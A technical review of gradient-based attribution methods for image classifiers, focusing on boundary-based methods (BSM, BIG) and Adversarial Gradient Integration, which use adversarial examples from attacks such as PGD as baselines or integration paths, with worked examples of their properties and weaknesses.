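# Attribution along paths to adversarial examples: boundary-based methods and their relation to gradient explanations

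## Gradients, baselines and adversarial examples

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each input feature for its part in the prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap. Boundary-based methods, the first of which appeared in 2021, compute the scores by adding up the model's gradients along a path between the input and a nearby adversarial example. An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of the input that the model puts in a different class. These methods combine earlier work on gradient-based explanation and on attacks against classifiers.

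### Class scores and their gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes one number for each class $c$, the class score or logit $f_c(x)$. The prediction is the class with the highest score. Most networks then apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Converting scores to probabilities preserves the ranking of the classes, but an explanation of the probability can differ from an explanation of the score. A pixel can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the score of "cat". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, but some later authors did not.

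Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, $f_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives of the class score. The saliency map consists of these derivatives, $\partial f_c(x)/\partial x$, evaluated at the input, and a single backward pass computes it. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute derivative across the three channels. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot.

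The maps do carry information about where an object is. The same paper used them to produce bounding boxes for the 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had never trained on object locations.

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. In a linear model, pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score. Gradient times input extends this to deep networks by multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f_c/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The resulting map is usually sharper than the saliency map.

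Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that some of that sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge in the image produces an edge in the product of gradient and input even where the gradient has none. They also noticed a worse problem, which is that every black pixel scores zero if black has the value 0. The map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can therefore never highlight the ball.

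Their main concern, though, was noise. Saliency maps tend to look speckled, with high values on pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the object. Possibly the network really does rely on those pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspected instead that the derivatives fluctuate at a scale too small to mean anything. To show this they moved along a line segment so short that the images at its two ends looked identical to a person. The model classified every image on the segment correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. SmoothGrad, their remedy, averages the saliency maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

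$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}(x+\varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad worked well with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and its maps hardly changed beyond about 50 noisy copies of the image. The evidence that its maps are better comes from comparing maps for 200 images by eye, because nobody has a correct map to check against.

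### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

All three methods use gradients at the input or close to it, and this can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the standard non-linear unit of modern image networks. The function equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Its output is 1 at the input $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$, so $x$ mattered. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is large enough to move some of the noisy copies of the input below 1.

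This problem is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually faded in a photograph and recorded the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. The output for the correct class rose early and was barely changing by the time the photograph was fully visible.

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a reference input, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input $x$:

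$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the point is $2\alpha$. The gradient there is 1 while $\alpha$ is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so its integral over $\alpha$ is ½. Multiplying by $x - x' = 2$ gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output from $f(0)$ to $f(2)$.

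For a real network, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually come within 5% of the true value. They suggest checking the approximation by comparing the sum of all the scores with the difference in output between the two ends of the path.

The straight line is only one possible route. A path method integrates the gradient along any path $\gamma$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$:

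$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Attributions can depend entirely on the path. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. If $x_1$ instead rises to its final value before $x_2$ changes, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Both attributions correctly sum to 1, the total change in output. Some methods choose a different path for this reason. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), for instance, replaces the straight line with a path that brings in the least important features first, to reduce noise.

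With so many possible attributions and no correct one to compare them with, Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms. Four of them recur throughout the literature on boundary-based methods:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.
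- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Symmetry: two features that can trade places without changing the function, and that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores.

The saturation example shows that plain gradients violate sensitivity. IG satisfies all four, while some boundary-based methods give up symmetry.

The 2017 paper also claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a set of axioms including completeness and implementation invariance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false as stated. The 2017 paper relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where the total cost never falls as demand rises, but a neural network's output can fall as its inputs increase. The result holds if another axiom is added.

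A second correction is that completeness guarantees sensitivity only on monotone paths, where each feature moves in only one direction. If a path doubles back, a feature with the same value at both ends can still receive credit that should go to the feature that changed. This correction is more relevant to attacks because their paths need not be monotone.

### The choice of baseline

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it does not help in choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an input that conveys no signal and on which the model's score is near zero, and for images they used black. But the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever an input pixel equals the corresponding baseline pixel, so that pixel's attribution is also zero. A black baseline therefore gives no credit to black pixels, even when they show a blackbird, as in an example from Lundstrom and colleagues. Any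 other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and an analyst uses a baseline of all zeros. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would be dying, but the attribution to blood sugar would be zero.

Reasonable-looking baselines can also produce contradictory attributions. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, computed IG for photographs of dogs with black and white baselines. More of the dog's pixels received credit when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, and credit moved to the background when the colours matched. Only the baseline changed, so the difference came entirely from the analyst's choice.

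Sturmfels and colleagues went through the obvious alternatives, and each has a cost:

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the input | Contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents "missing" |
| A blurred copy of the input | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the input by chance and lose their credit, unless one averages over many draws |
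| Many training images, averaged (Expected Gradients) | Needs more samples to converge |

The last option is perhaps the most principled, since its baselines are at least the kind of input the model was trained on. It also requires a lot of computation, which still motivates new work such as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026). Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two usual experimental tests of attribution methods. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as pixels are removed from the image, most important first, and lower is better. The insertion score is the corresponding area as pixels are added in the same order to a blurred copy of the image, and higher is better.

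Sturmfels and colleagues ran similar removal tests on 1,000 images. The uniform-noise, training-image and blurred baselines all did well. The blurred baseline did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favors methods that represent missing pixels the same way it does. This is one of several reasons to doubt such scores.

More recent results show how much the choice of baseline can matter. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports DiffID scores (higher is better) on 500 ImageNet images. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean-colour baseline and 0.304 with a blurred one. The paper's new method scored 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314, so its lead over IG was about 0.19 with the zero baseline but only 0.01 with the blurred one. When a table shows another method beating IG, the first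 thing to check is which baseline IG used.

Another objection to artificial baselines is that IG's total can include gradients that training has not constrained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, notes that the straight line from an all-zero image begins in a region with no training data, where the model extrapolates.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes clear which question the attribution answers. For example, "why this output and not the output for a black image?" and "why this output and not the output for an average image?" are different questions, and their answers need not agree. This seems right, and it means the problem is to find a baseline that corresponds to a question somebody wants answered. For a classifier, a natural question is why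 the model assigns the input to this class and not another. A suitable baseline would then be an input much like the original that the model assigns to a different class.

Boundary-based methods use adversarial examples as baselines. In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) motivated their method by citing IG's need for a reference input. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) makes the stronger claim that using adversarial examples as baselines eliminates the ambiguity of choosing one.

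That is too strong. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned against adversarially constructed baselines in 2017. A tiny, designed perturbation can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant" but is still full of content, so the attributions may reflect artefacts of the baseline as well as properties of the input. Their example started from a picture of another object, a microscope, whereas boundary-based methods perturb the image they explain. The concern still applies, because an adversarial example is about as far from an absence of signal as a baseline can be.

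### Decision boundaries and attacks

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. For a linear model with two classes, it is a flat surface that cuts the input space in two. A ReLU network applies a different linear function in each of many small regions of that space, so its decision boundaries consist of many flat pieces that meet at angles.

An adversarial example lies just across such a boundary. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines it as an input very close to $x$ that the model misclassifies. A set of allowed perturbations specifies how close the input must be. A common choice lets each pixel change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and the change needed to fool an ordinary network is often invisible to a person.

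An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example. Nearly all attacks relevant to attribution use gradients of the loss $L(x, y)$, which training minimises and which is large when the model gives label $y$ a low probability. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the current label until the model predicts any other class. A targeted attack decreases the loss for a chosen class, such as "cat", until the model predicts it.

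The simplest version takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in small steps of size $\eta$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

If a pixel has moved outside the allowed range, the projection $\Pi$ returns it to the edge of that range. For example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 and steps of 2, each round shifts a pixel up or down by 2, and no pixel ends up more than 8 away from its original value. Since only the sign of the gradient counts, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far in one step as a pixel with a huge one. PGD is stronger than the single-step attack because it recomputes the gradient after every step and can adjust to changes in the slope of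 the loss. A targeted attack replaces the plus with a minus and $y$ with the chosen class.

PGD searches for a high loss within the allowed range, not for the closest point on the boundary. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were nearly the same every time, which made PGD a dependable tool for testing defences. But the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular to each other. An attribution that takes its baseline from a randomly started PGD run therefore depends on which of many end points the run reaches, although all of them are about equally good as attacks.

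## Explaining a prediction by its nearest decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta argued that an explanation of a classification should describe the model's decision boundaries. They used adversarial examples mainly as a practical way to find those boundaries, rather than to get a better baseline.

The first version of their paper, *Boundary Attributions Provide Normal (Vector) Explanations* (2021), states the argument most fully. It first asks how to divide the model's output score among the input features, which is what saliency maps and Integrated Gradients do. It then asks how much each feature contributes to the decision to put the input in one class and not another. Only the first question makes sense for a model that predicts house prices. A classifier's label depends on which side of a decision boundary the input is on, so a change in score that keeps the input on the same side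 doesn't change the label. Wang and colleagues concluded that score attribution suits regression, while a classification needs an explanation in terms of boundaries.

### The argument from a linear classifier

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, which predicts the sign of $w^\top x + b$. Its boundary is the flat surface where $w^\top x + b = 0$, and the boundary normal is the unit vector $\hat n = w/\|w\|$. Moving in any direction less than 90 degrees from $w$ raises the score, but of these directions only $\hat n$ is perpendicular to the boundary. In the version published in 2022, Wang and colleagues call $\hat n$ the only vector that faithfully explains the classification. The older methods already describe the boundary of a linear model, because the gradient is $w$ everywhere and so the saliency map, SmoothGrad and the integral inside IG all return a multiple of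 $\hat n$.

One difficulty is that the normal is the same for every input. Take $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, so that $\hat n = (0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(3, 4)$ lies at a distance of 4 from the boundary and the input $(1.2, 1.6)$ at a distance of 1, yet both get the same explanation, as does any input on the other side. The first version of the paper dealt with this by defining an explanation as the normal, turned to point towards the input's side, together with the distance $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|$. The published version keeps only the vectors, which seems a loss because a heatmap of the normal does not show whether a case is borderline or clear.

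Whether only the normal is faithful also depends on what one wants to know. The normal points along the shortest path out of the class. Someone who wants to know which features of this particular input led to the decision may prefer $w_i x_i$, or $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ for some baseline $x'$, both of which vary from input to input.

### Polytopes in a ReLU network

To extend the argument to deep networks, Wang and colleagues use the geometry of ReLU units. A ReLU unit is off when its incoming value is negative and on otherwise. Once it is settled which units are on, the rest of the network is a chain of linear maps, so its output is a linear function of the input. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, call the set of inputs that share one on-off pattern an activation region. Each unit's status confines the input to one side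 of a flat surface, so the region is a convex polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. Crossing a face switches one unit on or off. Inside a polytope $P$, every class score has the form

$$f_c(x) = w_P^\top x + b_P$$

and its gradient is $w_P$ at every point. Each flat piece of a decision boundary ends at the faces of its own polytope.

The linear argument still works if the polytope around the input contains the closest piece of the decision boundary, but often that piece lies outside. The gradient at the input then belongs to a linear function that matches the network only within the polytope. The surface where that function reaches zero may lie outside the polytope, where the network computes a different linear function. In that case, the saliency map is normal to a surface that does not separate the classes.

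A small example shows how misleading this can be. Let the lead of the predicted class over its only rival be

$$m(x_1, x_2) = 4 - x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

At the input $(0, 0)$, the lead is 4, both units are off and the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the saliency map gives $x_2$ a score of zero. Yet the closest boundary point is $(0.7, 2.1)$, at a distance of 2.21, and reaching it mostly requires raising $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ alone never reaches the boundary, because the first unit switches on once $x_1$ passes 2 and keeps the lead at 2. The boundary that the gradient suggests at $x_1 = 4$ therefore doesn't exist.

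As evidence that this happens in real networks, Wang and colleagues note that attacks with many small steps succeed more often than single-step attacks, which they would not do if the first gradient already pointed at the closest boundary. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since the usual single-step attack uses only the signs of the gradient and so does not follow it exactly. Fromherz and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their algorithm checks whether a model gives the same label to everything within a certain radius of an input. It projects the input onto each nearby boundary surface, and it cannot decide when the projection lands outside the polytope that piece of boundary belongs to. On four small networks that classify handwritten digits, the basic algorithm left between 7 and 16 of 100 images undecided. These figures cover only boundaries within a small radius, so they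 only roughly indicate how common the problem is.

### Boundary-based Saliency Maps and Integrated Gradients

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to go to the boundary and take the gradient there. Let $x'$ be the closest adversarial example to $x$, which means that every point nearer to $x$ has the same label as $x$. The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient of the original class score at that point:

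$$\mathrm{BSM}(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x')}{\partial x'}$$

A deep network has many boundary pieces around any input, and two of them can have opposite normals, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Wang and colleagues choose the nearest and give two reasons to expect this to work, though they don't derive the rule. First, the training data largely determine where the boundaries run, so it "makes intuitive sense" that the nearer ones involve features more relevant to this input. Second, nearby boundaries show which small changes would alter the label.

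BSM uses a single piece of the boundary. In experiments on an ordinary network it did hardly better than a plain saliency map, which Wang and colleagues put down to all the other pieces it ignores. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is their attempt to include more of them. It is simply IG with the closest adversarial example as the baseline:

$$\mathrm{BIG}(x) = \mathrm{IG}(x;\, x')$$

The straight line from $x'$ to $x$ passes through a series of polytopes $P_1, \dots, P_K$. The gradient is constant inside each one, so the integral becomes a weighted sum. If $\ell_k$ is the length of the line inside $P_k$, then

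$$\mathrm{BIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\ell_k}{\|x - x'\|}\, w_{P_k,\,i}$$

A polytope that contains half the line gets half the weight. In the two-feature example, with $m$ as the class score, the line runs from $(0.7, 2.1)$ to $(0, 0)$ and crosses one face, at $x_2 = 1$. The gradient is $(-1, -3)$ over the first 52% of the line and $(-1, 0)$ over the remaining 48%, so the weighted average is about $(-1, -1.57)$. Multiplying by $x - x' = (-0.7, -2.1)$ gives scores of 0.7 for $x_1$ and 3.3 for $x_2$, which add up to the full lead of 4, as completeness requires. The second feature, whose score was zero in the saliency map, accounts for most of this total.

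The formula also shows where BIG departs from the argument behind it. In the example, 48% of the weight falls on $(-1, 0)$, which is normal to a non-existent boundary at $x_1 = 4$, although Wang and colleagues describe BIG as collecting the normals of nearby boundaries. They acknowledge that gradients along the path are normals of linear extensions of local boundaries, which is the same defect they found in saliency maps. BIG reduces this defect but does not remove it. BIG also multiplies the average gradient by $x - x'$, so its result is in general not a normal vector, even for a linear model. BSM applies the argument more literally, yet BIG gives better heatmaps. Some of BIG's success must therefore come from steps that the argument about normals does not justify, such as averaging over many gradients or multiplying by the displacement.

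BIG does share the argument's locality, since it stays close to the input throughout. A line from a black image to a photograph starts very far away and crosses boundaries that may have nothing to do with how the model classifies that photograph.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a photograph of two dogs, one black and one white, that a network labelled "Labrador retriever". IG with a black baseline credited the white dog's body and gave the black dog a mixture of positive and negative scores. BIG gave most of the credit to the black dog and less to the white one. To test which method was right, they removed each dog from the picture in turn. The prediction changed to "English foxhound" without the black dog and remained "Labrador retriever" without the white one.

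The test supports BIG, at least about which dog mattered more. But it used only one photograph, and the dog in question was black, so a black baseline would give its pixels scores near zero. A blurred or averaged baseline would have been a harder test. BIG avoids this problem because $x - x'$ is the perturbation that the attack added, which has no fixed relation to how dark a pixel is. However, BIG gives a score of zero to any pixel that the attack left unchanged, regardless of how the model uses it.

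### Searching for the closest boundary

Both definitions require finding the closest adversarial example. Finding it exactly is as hard as proving that a network is robust around an input, which is NP-hard for piecewise-linear networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

The algorithm of Fromherz and colleagues starts in the polytope around the input and checks it for decision boundaries. It then lists every neighbouring polytope that might lie within the search radius, one for each unit that could switch, and repeats the check in each. The list can grow very fast with the size of the network. GeoCert, an earlier exact tool, exceeded its 120-second limit on 9 of 100 digits for a network with three layers of 20 units, and on 80 for a network with nine such layers. Fromherz and colleagues' algorithm was much faster but still timed out on 37 of 100 inputs for the nine-layer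 network. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier that is far larger than either network.

They therefore approximate the closest boundary point with ordinary attacks. For the standard ImageNet model the procedure is as follows:

1. Run PGD with a limit on the Euclidean distance from the input. The limits range from 36/255, about 0.14, to 1.1 in seven stages, with at most 100 steps in each.
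2. Run the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation together with a penalty for failing to change the class.
3. Run AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two different losses.
4. Keep the closest adversarial example that any of the attacks found. If none succeeded, take the point where PGD stopped.
5. Compute IG from that point to the input with 20 intermediate points.

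On the standard ImageNet model, the search found an adversarial example for only 72.1% of the images, so the fallback in step 4 applied to the other 28%. For those images, the baseline has the same label as the input, and BIG integrates along a line that may not cross any decision boundary. BIG still returns a heatmap, and users can't tell from it that the search failed.

Even when an attack finds an adversarial example, a much closer one may exist. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, PGD's adversarial examples were on average 0.412 away from the input. Adding the Carlini-Wagner attack cut the average to 0.120. On the standard ImageNet model, the same addition changed the average only from 0.549 to 0.548. PGD may already have come near the closest boundary there, or 100 steps of Carlini-Wagner may have been too few to improve on it. Only an exact search could settle which is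 true. Adding AutoPGD brought no further improvement on either dataset.

The 20 intermediate points are a further approximation, since a polytope that lies entirely between two of them contributes nothing.

### The class score and the margin

The linear argument starts from a classifier with one output, whose sign decides between two classes. In that setting the score and the lead over the rival are the same number. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 scores. The boundary between the predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$ is the set where $f_c - f_j = 0$, so its normal points along the gradient of this difference, called the margin:

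$$\nabla (f_c - f_j) = \nabla f_c - \nabla f_j$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its attack on this difference, whereas BSM and BIG use $\nabla f_c$ alone. Wang and colleagues work with raw class scores because the softmax does not change their ranking, although it does change their gradients. Their proof that saliency maps approximate boundary normals also takes the normal to be the gradient of $f$ at $x'$. That is correct for a single output that is zero on the boundary, but not in general for one of several class scores.

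The difference can reverse an explanation. Suppose a linear model scores cats and dogs on two features, fur ($x_1$) and pointed ears ($x_2$):

$$f_{\text{cat}} = 5x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad f_{\text{dog}} = 5x_1 - x_2$$

For the input $(1, 1)$ the scores are 7 and 4, so the prediction is "cat". Fur raises both scores equally, so it cannot affect the choice. BSM still ranks fur as the more important feature, because BSM is the gradient of the cat score, $(5, 2)$. The margin is $3x_2$, and its gradient, $(0, 3)$, gives fur no weight.

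BIG does better here. The closest boundary point is $(1, 0)$, so the displacement is $(0, 1)$ and BIG gives fur a score of 0 and ears a score of 2. Because the search moves towards the true boundary, the factor $x - x'$ restores some of the information about the rival class that $\nabla f_c$ lacks. This is probably one reason BIG outperforms BSM. However, BIG accounts for only 2 points of the cat's 3-point lead, which correspond to the fall in the cat score from 7 to 5. The remaining point comes from the dog score, which rises from 4 to 5 along the same path.

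In a deep network the discrepancy can be much larger, because an attack may reach the boundary mainly by raising the rival's score. If the predicted class's score goes from 10 to 11 while the rival's goes from 7 to 11, the BIG attributions add up to −1, even though the predicted class led by 3 at the input. Completeness still holds, but for the change in the predicted class's score alone, which did not decide the classification.

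*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises a more fundamental objection. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all the class scores leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The predictions, decision boundaries and adversarial examples therefore stay the same, but the gradient of $f_c$ changes by $\nabla g$, for any choice of $g$. This known weakness of most attribution methods is worse for boundary-based ones, because two models with identical boundaries should get identical boundary explanations. Their BSM and BIG attributions can instead differ without limit.

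*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) puts the idea into practice by altering a classifier without changing its output probabilities and then applying Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses the gradients of a late layer. In a picture with a football, the heatmap from the raw scores highlights the wrong place. The problem could also affect people who explain their own, untampered models. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that separate training runs could produce models with equivalent predictions but very different raw scores.

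In practice, the gradients of class scores are far from arbitrary and often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because $f_c(x)$ can be read as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of class $c$, and training may happen to bring this implicit density close to the real distribution of images. Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, support this idea. Training models to match the data distribution better made the gradients more structured, and making the match worse degraded them. If they are right, $\nabla f_c$ shows what makes the picture look like a typical Labrador, so a heatmap based on it can look convincing without showing what separates a Labrador from other dogs.

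One correction is to use the margin $f_c - f_j$ in both methods, where $j$ is the class on the other side of the boundary. BSM becomes $\nabla(f_c - f_j)$ at $x'$, and BIG integrates the gradient of $f_c - f_j$. The function $g$ then cancels. The margin is zero at the boundary, so the attributions sum to the full lead, $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$. In the cat example, ears would get 3 and fur 0.

Using the softmax probability has nearly the same effect. Its gradient is

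$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla f_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla f_k\Big)$$

On the boundary between $c$ and $j$, the two classes have equal probability. If all other classes have negligible probability, both probabilities are ½ and the expression reduces to $\tfrac14(\nabla f_c - \nabla f_j)$, which is normal to the boundary. If the model spreads its probability over many classes, the gradient combines contributions from several competing classes.

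Work outside the boundary-based literature supports a similar conclusion. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang (2022) argue that explanations of a single class miss the features that discriminate between classes, since a feature that matters for one class may matter just as much for another. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented their approach with some corrections and extended it to vision transformers. It found that computing gradients from the softmax output instead of the raw scores is enough to get the contrast between classes. This would be a very small code change for BIG.

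### Which boundary to explain

Even with the correct normal, the nearest boundary may face a class that nobody had in mind. For a linear model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the distance from the input to the boundary with class $k$ as

$$\frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|}$$

The rival with the second-highest score has the smallest numerator, but its boundary may not be the nearest, because the distance also depends on the denominator. Suppose "Labrador" leads "golden retriever" by 1 and "teapot" by 6. The scores for the two dogs depend on similar features, so their weights differ little, say with a norm of 0.5, and the boundary between them is 2 away. If the norm of the difference for "teapot" is 6, that boundary is only 1 away. The nearest boundary then explains why the picture is classified as a Labrador and not a teapot, but most people would want to know why it is not classified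 as a golden retriever. *DeepFool* opens with a similar example from a real network, in which a tiny perturbation changes the predicted label from "whale" to "turtle".

Which boundary is nearest also depends on the distance measure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give versions of the formula for other norms, with a different denominator in each, so the closest class can change with the norm. For images, Euclidean distance between pixel values is a convention that doesn't closely match what the model or a person treats as similar. For tabular medical data the choice is even more arbitrary, since changing the unit of one measurement can change which boundary is nearest.

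Wang and colleagues could reply that BIG is meant to describe the model's local geometry, whichever class lies across the nearest boundary. That aim is coherent and suits someone who is debugging a model and wants to know how easily it fails. It fits less well with their original question of why the model chose this class and not others. A targeted attack on the runner-up class, with gradients of the margin, seems a more natural way to answer that question. Their experiments do not compare this approach with BIG.

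The earlier *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) does let the user choose the pair of classes. It works with networks that map each image to internal features and can map those features back to an image. The last layer is linear, so the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is a single flat surface in feature space, and a formula gives the point on it closest to the original image's features. The inverse map turns that point into an image, and the difference between this image and the original is the explanation. The method needs no adversarial attack, and it measures distance between internal features rather than between pixels. Its drawback is that standard classifiers such as ResNet50 are not invertible.

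*DiffCAM* (2025) explains a prediction without using the decision boundary. It compares the input with a reference group of real examples chosen by the user, such as all the images of one other class, and highlights where they differ. But the classifier may not rely on these differences to tell the groups apart, whereas the boundary normal is supposed to capture the differences it does rely on.

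## Using the route of an attack as the integration path

Like BIG, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), by Pan and colleagues, builds explanations from attacks. AGI adds up gradients along the route the attack followed, whereas BIG uses only the attack's end point and a straight line from there to the input. AGI's attacks are also targeted, so each one compares the predicted class with a specific other class.

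### Why this class and not that one

A saliency map or an IG heatmap is supposed to show why the model chose class $c$. Pan and colleagues instead ask a set of narrower questions, each about why the model chose $c$ over another class $j$. Pan (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications*, justifies the change by describing a softmax classifier as a collection of two-way decisions.

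The mathematical basis is that class probabilities sum to 1 for every input. Changing a pixel cannot alter that total, so the gradients of all the probabilities sum to zero:

$$\nabla P_c = -\sum_{j \neq c} \nabla P_j$$

Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the probability of "cat" at a rate of 0.30 and lowers the probabilities of "dog" and "car" at rates of 0.25 and 0.05. The drop in "dog" then accounts for five sixths of the pixel's effect on "cat".

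The identity holds for probabilities but not for raw class scores, which have no fixed total. An explanation built on it must therefore use gradients of the softmax output. This also lets AGI avoid the ambiguity of raw scores that affects BSM and BIG.

Pan and colleagues first considered a simpler attack that only lowers the probability of the predicted class. Ideally, it would end at a point where all classes are equally probable, which would make a neutral baseline. In practice, it usually ends in a single false class that the analyst can't choose. Targeting one false class at a time removes this uncertainty.

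### The two algorithms

The first algorithm handles one false class $j$. It starts at the input $x$ with a score of zero for every pixel and repeats the following steps:

1. Stop if the model now predicts $j$, or after $m$ steps.
2. Compute the gradient of $P_j$ at the current point, keep only the sign of each entry and multiply by the step size: $d = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla P_j(x))$.
3. Compute the gradient of $P_c$ at the same point, multiply it by $d$ pixel by pixel, and subtract the result from the scores.
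4. Move to $x + d$.

Step 3 subtracts because the attack moves away from the input, whereas a path method integrates towards it. A pixel's score increases when the attack changes the pixel in a direction that lowers $P_c$. The scores sum to roughly $P_c(x) - P_c(x')$, where $x'$ is the point where the attack stopped.

The second algorithm picks $k$ false classes at random, runs the first algorithm for each of them from the original input, and adds up the results.

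The first algorithm can be applied to the cat and dog model from the previous section. In that model, fur ($x_1$) raises both scores equally, and the cat score exceeds the dog score by $3x_2$, where $x_2$ stands for pointed ears. At the input $(1, 1)$, the probability of "cat" is 0.95. The gradient of the dog's probability is zero for fur and negative for ears, so the attack lowers only $x_2$. With a step of 0.4, $x_2$ goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, where the model predicts "dog". The three steps attribute 0.05, 0.15 and 0.27 to ears, a total of 0.47, and nothing to fur, whereas BSM ranked fur first for the same model.

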